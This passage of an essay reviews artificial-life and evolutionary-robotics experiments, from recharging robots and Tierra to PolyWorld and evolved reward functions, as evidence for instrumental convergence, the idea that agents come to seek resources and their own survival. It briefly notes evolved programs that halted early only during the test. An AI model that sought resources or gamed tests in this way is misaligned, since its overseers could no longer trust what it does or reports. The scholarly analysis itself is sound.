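No robot in Floreano and Mondada's experiment worked out that it needed power. They describe finding the charger and returning to it in time as sub-goals "created by the agent itself" to maximise a more general score. That would be a striking example of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind if it were literally true, but if anything created the sub-goals, it was selection. The test with the moved lamp also makes it doubtful that "goal" is the right word for the result.

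One could also object that the experimenters set up nearly everything self-maintenance requires and left evolution to fill in the last step. They gave the robot a battery gauge, a floor sensor that could recognise the charger, and a light that marked its location. The score they used rose the longer the robot lived. The arena was small enough for a robot to find the charger by accident, so selection could act on recharging from early in the run.

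The researchers were open about their part in this. Their stated aim was to see whether the robot would discover the charger, and Floreano writes in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* that human design still plays a fundamental role in the choice of controller, genetic encoding and fitness function. He describes the method as enriching the environment so that it puts pressure on the robots to do more complex things. Floreano and Keller later called the set-up "a situation selecting for homing ability", which seems fairer than saying that the agent created its own sub-goals.

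The later experiments show that recharging didn't depend on any one of these aids. Seth's low-noise robots kept themselves charged while making little use of the gauge or the light. Godzik and colleagues left out the floor sensor and the fixed location, and recharging still evolved. They supplied a ready-made behaviour for following light, but the supervisors hardly ever used it because it was slower than the one for avoiding obstacles. Instead, the robots spun until they faced the light and then drove to it in obstacle-avoidance mode. All the versions did have a charger within reach and a total score that grew with the time a robot kept running.

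The objection is weaker as a reason to dismiss the result altogether. Any test of instrumental convergence has to include something worth getting, because the thesis doesn't predict that agents will obtain resources that aren't there, and Bostrom makes an exception for agents with no easy way to get and use them. Walter decided what a tortoise would do when its battery ran low, whereas Floreano and Mondada left that to mutation and selection. Their robots could have evolved to ignore the charger, and in the arena with obstacles most of them never learned to use it properly.

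The objection does succeed against any general conclusion about goals. The experimenters chose a task in which a longer life meant more points, so we can't tell from their result how many other tasks are like that. The later work didn't try very different tasks. Seth kept the original score, and Godzik and colleagues rewarded forward speed, so in all three experiments the robots earned points for moving about. The closest to a different goal is in an earlier simulation by Floreano, which he and Mondada mention as a parallel. Its agents scored only for food eaten and had to carry it to a nest before they could eat it. They evolved to visit the nest regularly, but as a means of scoring points rather than of staying alive.

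A more direct test would keep the robot and the arena and change only the scoring, for instance by dividing the score by the number of steps lived or by ending every life at step 50. If the arithmetic above is right, regular recharging should then fail to evolve, or disappear from a population that already had it. Floreano and Mondada instead proposed dropping the score and copying whichever robots lived longest, which would have selected directly for survival.

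## What do self-copying programs compete for?

A computer chose which of Floreano and Mondada's robots to copy, but many digital organisms copy themselves. Selection among these organisms is implicit and depends only on reproduction.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world of machine-code programs inside a simulated computer. Ray, an ecologist, treated processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space.

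1. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has a block that only it can write to, but any program can read another's code and even run it.
2. Each program has its own simulated processor. The processors take short turns, which Ray could make equal or proportional to a program's size. Equal turns favour short programs.
3. To reproduce, a program requests a second block of memory, copies itself into it one instruction at a time and divides. The copy then gets its own processor.
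4. The system flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also makes an error about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.
5. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back, and programs that cause errors move forward, so old and faulty ones tend to go first.

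Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction ancestor, himself. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length and copied itself, which took 839 processor steps the first time. Ray built in copying, along with the rules about memory, turns and death, but gave the ancestor no other abilities. Once about 375 copies had filled the available memory, a new program could get space only if the reaper removed an old one.

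Over roughly a billion executed instructions, these other kinds of program evolved.

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over the processors of parasites |
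| Social program | 61 | Runs its own code, but only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Captures control as it passes between social programs |

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce the first parasite. Programs find code by searching for short marker patterns, and this mutation turns the marker for the copying code into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying code. When one of these offspring searches for that code, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If it reaches an intact program within a few hundred instructions, the parasite uses that program's code to copy itself.

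The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite has less code to copy, so it competes well for space. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find any copying code. They make errors and the reaper removes them, which lets the hosts recover.

Ray tested resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts. It reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. He also tested 15 versions of the 51-instruction parasite against a resistant host, and only one could persist.

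The hyper-parasite takes processor time from parasites as well as using its own. A parasite's processor normally returns to the parasite after running a host's copying code. After running the hyper-parasite's copying code, it instead runs the code that measures the hyper-parasite, which replaces the parasite's location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

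Ray's design made both the parasitism and the theft of processor time possible by letting programs run one another's code, though he is right that these interactions "are not programmed into the system". *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (Taylor, 1999) describes a similar system called Cosmos, in which programs normally can't read their neighbours' code. No parasites evolved in Cosmos, as Taylor had expected, and he warns against generalising from any one such system.

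### More copies from the same processor time

Programs in Tierra also became much better at copying themselves. Ray's companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports runs that favoured short programs. The smallest self-copier to evolve was 22 instructions long and needed 146 steps to make its first copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Most of this gain came from having less to copy, since the steps needed per instruction fell only from about 10.5 to 6.6. Other runs under the same conditions stalled at 27 or 30 instructions.

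A run of 15 billion instructions produced a clearer case of resource capture. One program was 36 instructions long, but it doubled its measured length before requesting memory, so it received 72 spaces. In that run, the length of a program's turn depended on the size of its memory block, so the program got twice as much processor time as it would have with a 36-space block. It needed extra instructions to stop copying at the right point, which increased the steps per copied instruction from five to six, but the doubled turn more than made up for this.

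Taylor argues that Tierran programs compete only for space and "are not even really competing for energy", because every program in memory gets a turn on the processor. He is right that programs don't have to compete for their first turn, but a program with longer turns can make more copies before the reaper removes it, so selection can still favour getting more processor time.

Cosmos made programs compete for energy. Taylor scattered energy tokens around a grid, and programs needed them to keep running. The programs that spread often contained extra instructions for collecting tokens. The collecting instruction was part of the programming language, so it didn't have to evolve, but nobody specified how often a program should use it.

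### Copiers without an ancestor

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. Nils Barricelli had earlier tried to do without one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes his "numerical organisms", in which self-copying structures emerge from simple interacting elements. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes and let programs overwrite one another.

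Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, written in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and form loops.

In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte string and runs it for a limited time. It then cuts the string in half and puts both halves back. The system never adds or removes a program, so a program can copy itself only by overwriting its partner's 64 bytes, which are the resource that programs compete for.

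Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had two ways to detect when copiers took over. One was a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the individual bytes − compressed size ÷ original length

Both terms are measured in bits per byte. The first is high when many different byte values are common, and the second is low when the whole collection compresses well. Random bytes are varied but barely compress, so they score close to zero. Thousands of copies of a varied program compress very well, so they score much higher.

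The other method attached a label to every byte and copied the label whenever a program copied the byte. There were about 8 million different labels at the start. Without a takeover, the number gradually fell to about 3 million. In a takeover, it dropped suddenly, and a few labels came to dominate. The labels also let the researchers trace one run's first copier to a particular program at about epoch 2,355.

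Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers ran several controls to find out why.

| Condition | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| One handwritten copier added | 128 | 22% |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The short runs tested whether the random starting programs already included a copier. A single copier took over about a fifth of the time, so three takeovers in 1,000 runs suggest that only about 14 runs had a copier at or near the start, far too few to explain the 40%. Mutation wasn't necessary, since takeovers were about as common without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

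Self-copying programs also arose in other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier either. But when the researchers added a handwritten copier, it often took over. So the ability to spread isn't enough for copiers to appear if the shortest one is too long to arise by chance.

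Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up that shares two authors with *Computational Life*, revised that paper's conclusion. In *BFF*, they tested each program directly instead of waiting for a takeover. Their detector runs a program and its descendants with random partners for five generations and checks how many of the program's bytes remain. They then compared the interacting programs with random ones that never interacted.

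| Source of programs | Average number tested before finding a copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with byte frequencies taken from interacting programs | 1.7 million |
| Random, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction finds copiers about six times faster than plain random sampling, but random sampling with better-chosen byte frequencies is faster than both. Drawing whole new programs changes far more bytes than interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating only one byte in 200 at a time. This took 1.9 million programs with the best frequencies, which was faster than interaction, but 950 million with equal frequencies. Interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to find copiers, though it isn't useless either,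 since someone had to choose the better frequencies.

Copiers do need interaction to spread, because they spread by overwriting other programs. The earlier work used takeovers as its sign that copiers existed, so it couldn't separate their appearance from their spread.

In these experiments, people still supplied a language with an instruction for copying a byte and a system that joins programs and runs them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules), where the replicator itself contains the machinery that builds the copy.

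### When programs have something else to do

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also required each program to calculate the value of a polynomial. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor. Programs that passed a test had a 100% chance of being picked for an interaction, less a penalty for long running times, while the rest had a 30% chance. Passing gave a program more opportunities to copy itself but didn't copy it automatically.

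The first successful copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve polynomials, and the number of polynomials solved fell. Later copiers used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying. The rest of the program was free for arithmetic, and the number of polynomials solved rose again.

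Mutations were less likely to break the compact copiers, so they also took over when there was no task, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, a different compact copier evolved. When the system copied programs automatically, they solved more of the harder polynomials, because having to carry copying code had limited what else they could do.

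The ability to solve polynomials spread because it helped programs reproduce. This looks a little like instrumental convergence, but with means and end reversed. The running-time penalty similarly led programs to stop once they had an answer, and in a minority of runs some programs halted early only during the test.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) scored programs on their survival in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a memory of typically 8,000 cells and compete to crash one another. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and the computer kept those that did best in battle. In each round, a new program had to defeat all the previous winners.

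Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Together they beat or drew with 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds, the winners did better against opponents they hadn't met, and winners from separate runs behaved more alike. This convergence was not instrumental, because the goal in every run was the same, to outlast the other programs.

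### Do the programs seek resources?

There is a good case for saying that self-copying programs seek resources. The 36-instruction program in Tierra doubled its memory request, and the best explanation for why that code was common is that it gained the program more processor time. People commonly say that plants seek light on much the same grounds, without supposing that a plant has any idea of light. Whether programs represent memory as a goal also makes little difference to predicting which ones will fill a computer's memory.

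Cicala and colleagues' experiment with the missing instruction does not clearly strengthen this case. When one way of copying was unavailable, the population evolved another. Reaching the same end by different means is often a sign of seeking, but no individual program tried one way of copying, failed and switched to another.

The case for saying no is that individual programs act the same way whether or not they gain from it. If Ray had changed the rules to give every program equal turns, the 36-instruction program would still have requested twice the memory it needed. It would have copied itself more slowly and got no extra processor time in return. Likewise, a copier in *Computational Life* overwrites its partner even when the partner is already an identical copy, which gains it nothing.

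The robot in Lausanne avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove to it when the battery was empty. Nothing similar seems to control how these programs take memory or processor time. Taylor also doubts that a world like Tierra selects for self-maintenance, because no program there gains matter or energy by damaging another. Selection favours leaving copies, which need not involve protecting the original, and some digital organisms have even evolved to sacrifice themselves.

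I think these programs "seek" resources only in a weaker sense than plants do, because many plants at least turn when the light moves. The programs don't look for another source if the first one fails.

Self-copying programs are limited evidence for instrumental convergence. They did use processor time and memory as means to an end, and nobody had to program them to steal either. But in Tierra and *Computational Life*, the only end was reproduction, which selection tested directly.

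## What do simulated creatures evolve when no goal is set?

The programs in Tierra didn't have to search for processor time, since they received it wherever they were. Other researchers have put creatures with senses and neural networks into simulated landscapes where food is some distance away, so a creature usually has to move to stay alive. As in Tierra, selection is implicit. The results look far more like animal life than anything in Tierra, which makes it easy to read too much into them.

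### PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger built one of the best-known of these worlds. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a flat plain where food grows in random places. Each creature sees a thin strip of coloured pixels and has a neural network with seven outputs, each controlling one built-in behaviour: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing its vision and lighting up its face. Genes set the creature's size, strength, top speed, lifespan and network layout, and the network's connections then change with use. The ability to eat was built in, but the creatures had to evolve to use it at useful moments.

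The energy rules were roughly these:

- Every action costs energy, and so does every neuron. Large or strong creatures use more.
- A creature regains energy by eating food at the spot where it stands.
- Two creatures that touch can have a child if both activate their mating output.
- A creature can attack any other that it touches. The attack drains the victim's health but not its value as food, and a dead creature turns into food.

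Many populations couldn't sustain themselves at first. When numbers fell below a minimum, the program added new creatures, some random and some bred from those with the best scores for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and having energy left at death. The score stopped having any effect once births kept the population going. Some runs never needed added creatures, while others always did. So in some of the successful runs, the program had explicitly rewarded eating before selection became implicit.

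Three ways of life appeared repeatedly. The first successful population were what Yaeger called "frenetic joggers", which ran straight ahead at full speed and constantly tried to eat and mate. Their world had no barriers, wrapped around at the edges and held plenty of food, so they came across enough food and mates without looking for either.

"Edge runners" circled the edge of the world. Runners that died along the way left food for the rest, and a runner could find a mate by going a little faster or slower than the others. According to Yaeger's web page *Polyworld Movies*, one population evolved to run for most of their lives and then stop, which let them have three or four offspring with passing runners.

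The "indolent cannibals" hardly went anywhere. They stayed beside their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. For a while Yaeger got no other kind of population, "to the point that it began to worry me". He traced the cause to his own program, which gave every newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents.

Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy. Under the original rule, parents that killed and ate their child could gain nearly 100 units, even with no other food in reach. Yaeger then made each parent give the child a share of its own energy, set by its genes. If two parents give 50 units each, eating the child returns at most the 100 they gave, and they have also used energy on the mating and the killing. In the paper, Yaeger reports only occasional flare-ups after this change, near the corners, where creatures with poor steering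 got stuck. The web page mentions clusters and drifting swarms, but no further static colonies.

Such colonies still formed when Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures normally left behind, so he concluded that the creatures benefited mainly from having mates close by. This is consistent with the accounting explanation if newborns still got their energy free at the time. Every birth would then have brought in new energy, and a colony could have kept going without eating at all. Hunger was mostly not the reason these creatures killed and ate their relatives, though an observer would probably have assumed it was.

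In another world, creatures that crossed the edge died instantly. The population evolved to turn in tight circles, which kept them away from the edge but still brought them into contact with food and one another. In later runs, creatures responded more to what was happening nearby. Some fled or fought back when attacked, and some slowed down on patches of food. In the paper's most recent run, creatures circled food as they ate it and followed one another in small swarms. Yaeger identified these behaviours mostly by watching, without counting how often they occurred or analysing the networks that produced them. These observations are good evidence that such behaviours can evolve in PolyWorld, but weak evidence about how reliably they evolve or how they work.

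### Robots that reproduce by meeting

To reproduce, creatures in PolyWorld have to activate a mating output. Robots running the mEDEA algorithm broadcast their genomes, so they only have to come close to another robot. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues (2012) tested mEDEA on 100 simulated robots, with generations of 400 time steps, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. At the end of each generation, each robot replaced its genome with a mutated copy of one it had received, so a genome survived only through the copies its robot had broadcast. A robot that had received none stopped and waited until an active robot passed. If every robot met every other one, all genomes would have an equal chance of being passed on and there would be no selection.

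When the robots also need energy, seeking food can conflict with meeting other robots. A robot that stays near food keeps running but may meet few others, while one that ignores food may meet many, but only until its energy runs out. Bredeche and colleagues expected evolution to settle on a compromise.

The experimenters let the robots run for 75 generations without needing energy. The robots evolved to avoid obstacles, but they didn't explore much. The experimenters then made each robot use one unit of energy per time step, whether it moved or not. A full store held 400 units, enough for exactly one generation. The arena now had 2,000 food items, each containing 100 units, which grew back more slowly when more robots were active. With all 100 robots running, an eaten item took 4,000 steps to return, so the arena could supply at most 50 units per step, while the robots used 100.

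Over 100 runs, the number of active robots and the number of genomes they received dropped after the switch, then recovered quickly. The robots now travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out, and under some conditions they drove towards food. As a check, the experimenters copied genomes from different generations into the same arena and let them compete without mutation. Genomes from later generations generally took over more robots.

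The average robot gathered only about as much energy as it used. Bredeche and colleagues suggest that a robot that gathered more would have met fewer other robots. Surplus energy probably also did little for the genome that gathered it, because the energy stayed in the robot when the robot switched to a genome from elsewhere. Populations died out in only three of the 100 runs, but the task was harder than this suggests, because the program refilled any robot that had stopped, which let a population recover from a bad generation.

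In a further experiment, Bredeche and colleagues separated meeting from feeding. The arena contained no food, and the robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that gave them nothing. The researchers varied the number of robots and the broadcast range, then classified one run from each of 213 combinations. The robots gathered at the sun in 59% of these runs, gathered on the opposite side in 8%, and died out in 20%. With 50 or more robots, 85% of runs ended with everyone heading for the sun. The sun was useful only as a meeting place, although the behaviour looks like basking or feeding.

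The researchers repeated this on up to 20 real robots, each about 7 cm across, in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres. The trial they describe most fully used 19 robots and generations of about 70 seconds. The robots began to gather at the sun but stopped after about 400 seconds, and the number still active fell to eight. Later all 19 were active, most of them near the sun. When an experimenter moved the sun to the other end, a few robots dropped out, and the rest slowly converged on the new position. Seven similar trials gave comparable results. These results show that the algorithm works on real robots with unreliable sensors, although a restart rule helped by giving a random genome to any robot idle for five generations. The task involved no food, so the trials don't show that real robots would evolve to forage.

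### Foraging and killing in larger worlds

These populations were small, and Bredeche and colleagues found that small populations were more likely to die out. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues used graphics processors to simulate more than 60,000 creatures at once on a grid of about a million cells. Each creature had its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable values and no memory. A child received a mutated copy of its parent's network.

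The creatures needed water, energy and biomass. Every action used some water and energy. Biomass was the material of their bodies, so a creature had to collect a surplus of it before it could reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changed. When a creature died, whatever it was carrying stayed where it fell, and new energy grew slowly on loose biomass. A creature that ran short of a vital resource lost health quickly and died, and the rest eventually died of old age.

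In a world with water on one side and a dry beach on the other, creatures without a compass sense usually drove themselves extinct. They wandered onto the beach, couldn't find the way back and died there. Each death moved biomass from the water to the beach, until too little was left in the water to feed the population. In one typical run, extinction took about 185,000 steps.

Other creatures could sense which of four directions they were facing. Their populations also shrank at first, but then some creatures began to walk inland, eat the biomass their predecessors had left, and return to the water. The creatures had no memory, so they could turn back only in response to what they sensed at that moment, probably including how much water they were carrying.

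Bejjani and colleagues counted this long-range gathering as having evolved if loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times for up to two million steps.

| World size (cells) | Starting population | With compass: gathering evolved | With compass: died out | No compass: gathering evolved | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
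| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

One population in the smallest world died out even though it had evolved to gather. Gathering was more reliable in larger worlds, but the creatures that succeeded in small worlds cleared far more of the beach. The first drop in biomass averaged 82% in the smallest world and 14% in the largest.

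Because each condition had only four runs, the researchers ran 192 more in two of the world sizes. In the 512-cell world, gathering began at about six times the rate it did in the 128-cell world, and extinction happened at about a twenty-fifth of the rate. Having a compass raised the rate at which gathering began by a factor of about 35.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world is equivalent to many small ones side by side, with more chances for a lucky mutation. They compared 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones and 64 small ones, with the same total area and number of starting creatures in each group. With a compass, gathering evolved in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. They think larger populations are less likely to die out, and that useful mutations take longer to spread across a big map,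 which leaves more variety for selection. The starting number of creatures mattered little. On a map of fixed size, starting with 128 or 8,192 creatures led to similar populations within 50,000 steps, because resources limited both.

The shape of the land also affected whether creatures evolved to gather. In the 512-cell world, creatures with a compass did so in all four runs each on an island and an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They did so in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no rule that simple works.

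Gathering inland rarely evolved in the creatures without a compass, even though it would have been very useful to them. Floreano and Mondada had similar trouble with obstacles, but here the failure to evolve a useful behavior wiped out whole populations.

The researchers studied sight and attacks in a world covered by water. A creature could attack the nine cells in front of it, killing everything there, and then eat what its victims were carrying. Creatures in some populations could see a 7 × 7 patch around them, while those in others were blind. The averages for the 512-cell world were as follows.

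| | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Sighted creatures wandered less to find food, and they attacked less often but a larger share of their attacks hit. Both differences were less clear in smaller worlds. In the 128-cell world, some blind populations killed about one creature per attack, a higher rate than sighted populations. Bejjani and colleagues found that high kill rates in blind populations sometimes came from crowding, because a blind attack on a packed corner is likely to hit.

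Seeing only a 3 × 3 patch was little better than being blind. When the researchers halved attack damage in a 256-cell world, the creatures attacked much less and the population grew. That suggests killing had spread because it benefited the attackers. But the figures are for kills rather than meals, so some attacks may have helped the attacker by removing a competitor rather than by providing food.

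### Smaller experiments from 2026

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) removed nearly everything except survival. A controller with only 20 adjustable values moves a simulated body around a dish. The controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly when the body is near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. A separate built-in command weakly pushes the body towards the food's estimated location.

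In the first version, controllers evolved to push constantly backwards. This slowed the body so much that it stopped turning, and the combined forces held it just inside the feeding area. The controller did not use its senses. A hand-built controller that steered by them did better, so selection had produced a solution that was easy to reach but not the best possible. Shkolnikov then made the estimate out of date, and the controllers evolved to use their food sensor. The share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. When he reversed left and right in the sensor, populations that were still evolving adapted. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, much as Floreano's robot drove to the moved lamp.

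Implicit selection also needs a population that lasts, which can be hard to arrange. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar, 2026), simulated four-legged robots could mate only inside certain zones, and died at random with a probability that depended on age. None of the 192 runs reached 100 generations, because the population died out in 182 and grew past the limit in the other ten. Simpler runs all finished when there were no zones and the program kept whichever robots walked best. When Peterson and colleagues made deaths depend on crowding instead of age, 97% of runs finished, but the robots became worse at walking. PolyWorld and mEDEA avoided this problem partly because their designers limited the population or fixed the number of robots.

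### Why this foraging is a weak test

The creatures in these worlds got better at finding food because those that didn't left fewer descendants, or none. This is direct selection, as with the sweeping robots whose engineers copied whichever ones were still running. The link between food and reproduction is especially tight in the world of Bejjani and colleagues, where creatures make their offspring out of the biomass they collect. Asking whether they will evolve to collect it is close to asking whether selection works at all. The open questions were how they would do it and whether they would manage before the population died out.

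Instrumental convergence is about agents with different final goals, but selection in all these worlds favours leaving copies. When gathering evolves on a beach and again on an island, similar behaviour has evolved in different places for the same end. Foraging could still be called a means, since the creatures eat in order to reproduce, but in that sense nearly everything an animal does is a means.

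Leaving out the score doesn't stop selection for survival and resources. Shkolnikov stresses that his controllers receive no objective or reward, but he grants that lasting longer amounts to a fitness criterion for the population. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness function from a simulated population and reports that evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs. But the program still chose survivors by comparing them on energy efficiency, how well they acquired resources and how stable their interactions were. It therefore selected directly for getting resources, even though it didn't combine the three measures into one number.

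A lifelike search for food can also arise from simple networks, even without selection. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (Charterton, Borg and Ekárt, 2026) did use a score, which rose when a creature ate food and fell when it ate poison. But when creatures sensed the position of the nearest item and got no information about other creatures, about a tenth of the successful runs reached the target score in the first generation, before any selection. Networks that linked the item's position directly to movement were enough.

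A better test would keep the creatures and the food but select for something else. *Polyworld Movies* describes some later PolyWorld runs in which Yaeger came close to this. In one experiment with ordinary selection, all the food appeared in one quarter of the world and periodically moved to the next. The creatures ignored it at first, but evolved to reach each new patch fairly quickly. In another, Yaeger scored creatures by the complexity of activity in their neural networks, and the program bred new creatures from the high scorers. Complexity rose to about three times its level in comparable runs without this score. The creatures' behaviour changed over time, but they never paid much attention to the food.

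The second experiment differed from the first in its score, its pattern of food, and its barriers, which slowly grew between the patches. Yaeger adds that ordinary selection hadn't done well in that set-up either, so the score may not be the only reason the creatures neglected their food. It is plausibly part of the reason, though, because eating could raise a creature's score only by making its network activity more complex or by giving it more time to build up its score.

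## Does evolution produce a drive to survive, or only behaviour that helps survival?

Most of the evolved robots and creatures described so far inherited their behaviour. Evolution can also shape behaviour less directly, by setting what an agent is rewarded for. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is only a number that the program calculates, and needn't involve any feeling.

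Unlike most evolved robots, an agent of this kind has a goal that researchers can read from its genes, so they can check whether that goal is survival.

### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

Ackley and Littman published an early experiment of this kind in 1991. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes its agents as living on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Agents could only move to a neighbouring square, and a move could result in eating or being eaten. They died if they ran out of energy, and could reproduce once they had stored enough. Selection was implicit, as in the foraging worlds of the previous section.

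Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in the agent's surroundings and energy level and produced a single number for how good the situation was. The genome set all of this network's connections, which stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's next step. The genome set only its starting values, which learning could then change.

Learning worked as follows at each time step.

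1. The evaluation network scores the current situation.
2. The program compares this score with the one from the step before.
3. If the score has gone up, the program makes the last action more likely in similar situations. If it has gone down, the program makes that action less likely.
4. The adjusted action network chooses the next step.

An agent that inherits a high score for being near food will tend to learn to approach it, but an agent that inherits a low score would learn just as readily to move away, and would probably starve.

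Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before they died out. On average, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out far sooner.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) criticise the original study for leaving out statistical tests and many of the settings needed to repeat it. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. Each trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

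| Agents | Average survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Evolution alone did worse than random movement, which suggests that 2,000 steps were too few for selection to have much effect. Ackley and Littman described effects that took over three million steps.

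The survival times show that learning helped, but they are weak evidence that evolved goals did. Agents that only learned had evaluation networks that selection hadn't shaped, yet they lasted only 61 steps less than agents that also evolved. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo gained 202 steps by replacing the neural networks with lists of adjustable if-then rules.

The genes in Ackley and Littman's experiment are better evidence. In early generations, the genes that affected how agents evaluated food varied less between agents than the genes for inborn behaviour towards food. Later this pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman concluded that agents at first had to learn to approach food, so they needed an inherited evaluation that favoured it, and that this evaluation mattered less once their descendants approached food from birth. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that individuals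 once had to learn becomes inborn. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

Ackley and Littman also described "shielding", in which good inborn behaviour protects a badly adapted learning system from selection. An inherited goal can therefore drift away from what keeps agents alive, as long as their inborn behaviour is good enough without it.

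### Evolving a fear of predators

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, reduced the inherited goals to four numbers, which made them much easier to read. They built on their 2024 study, in which agents evolved rewards for food and movement under similar rules of birth and death, by adding predators.

Prey and predators are discs that push themselves around a walled square. Prey eat food items, which appear at random places at a rate of one every two steps, up to a maximum of 600. Predators eat only prey. The main rules are these:

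- Prey gain one unit of energy from each food item, and a predator gains 60% of the energy of any prey it catches. All agents lose energy at every step, partly at a fixed rate and partly in proportion to how hard they push.
- An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. It may also die at any step, with a probability that rises with age and with low energy. For prey, the risk climbs steeply below about 15 units.
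- Each agent reproduces alone, with a probability of κ / (1 + exp(ζ − βe)) per step, where e is its energy and the other letters are constants. This probability follows an S-shaped curve. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units for a birth to become likely, and predators 240 to 260.

An agent's reward at each step is

r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act a + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred

where n is the number of items or prey it has just eaten and a is how hard it is pushing, as a share of the maximum. The two s terms show how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. The four w values are the genes. They start close to zero, so the first agents are nearly indifferent to everything, and each child inherits its parent's values with random changes.

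If a prey has a w_eat of 20 and a w_pred of −20, each meal adds 20 to its reward. A predator at a closeness of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 per step, so 20 steps at that distance cancel out one meal. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred "fear", and the word means only that here.

Every newborn agent starts with a random neural network and learns its behaviour from scratch. The network receives the agent's energy level as an input, but no gene can make having energy or being alive rewarding in itself.

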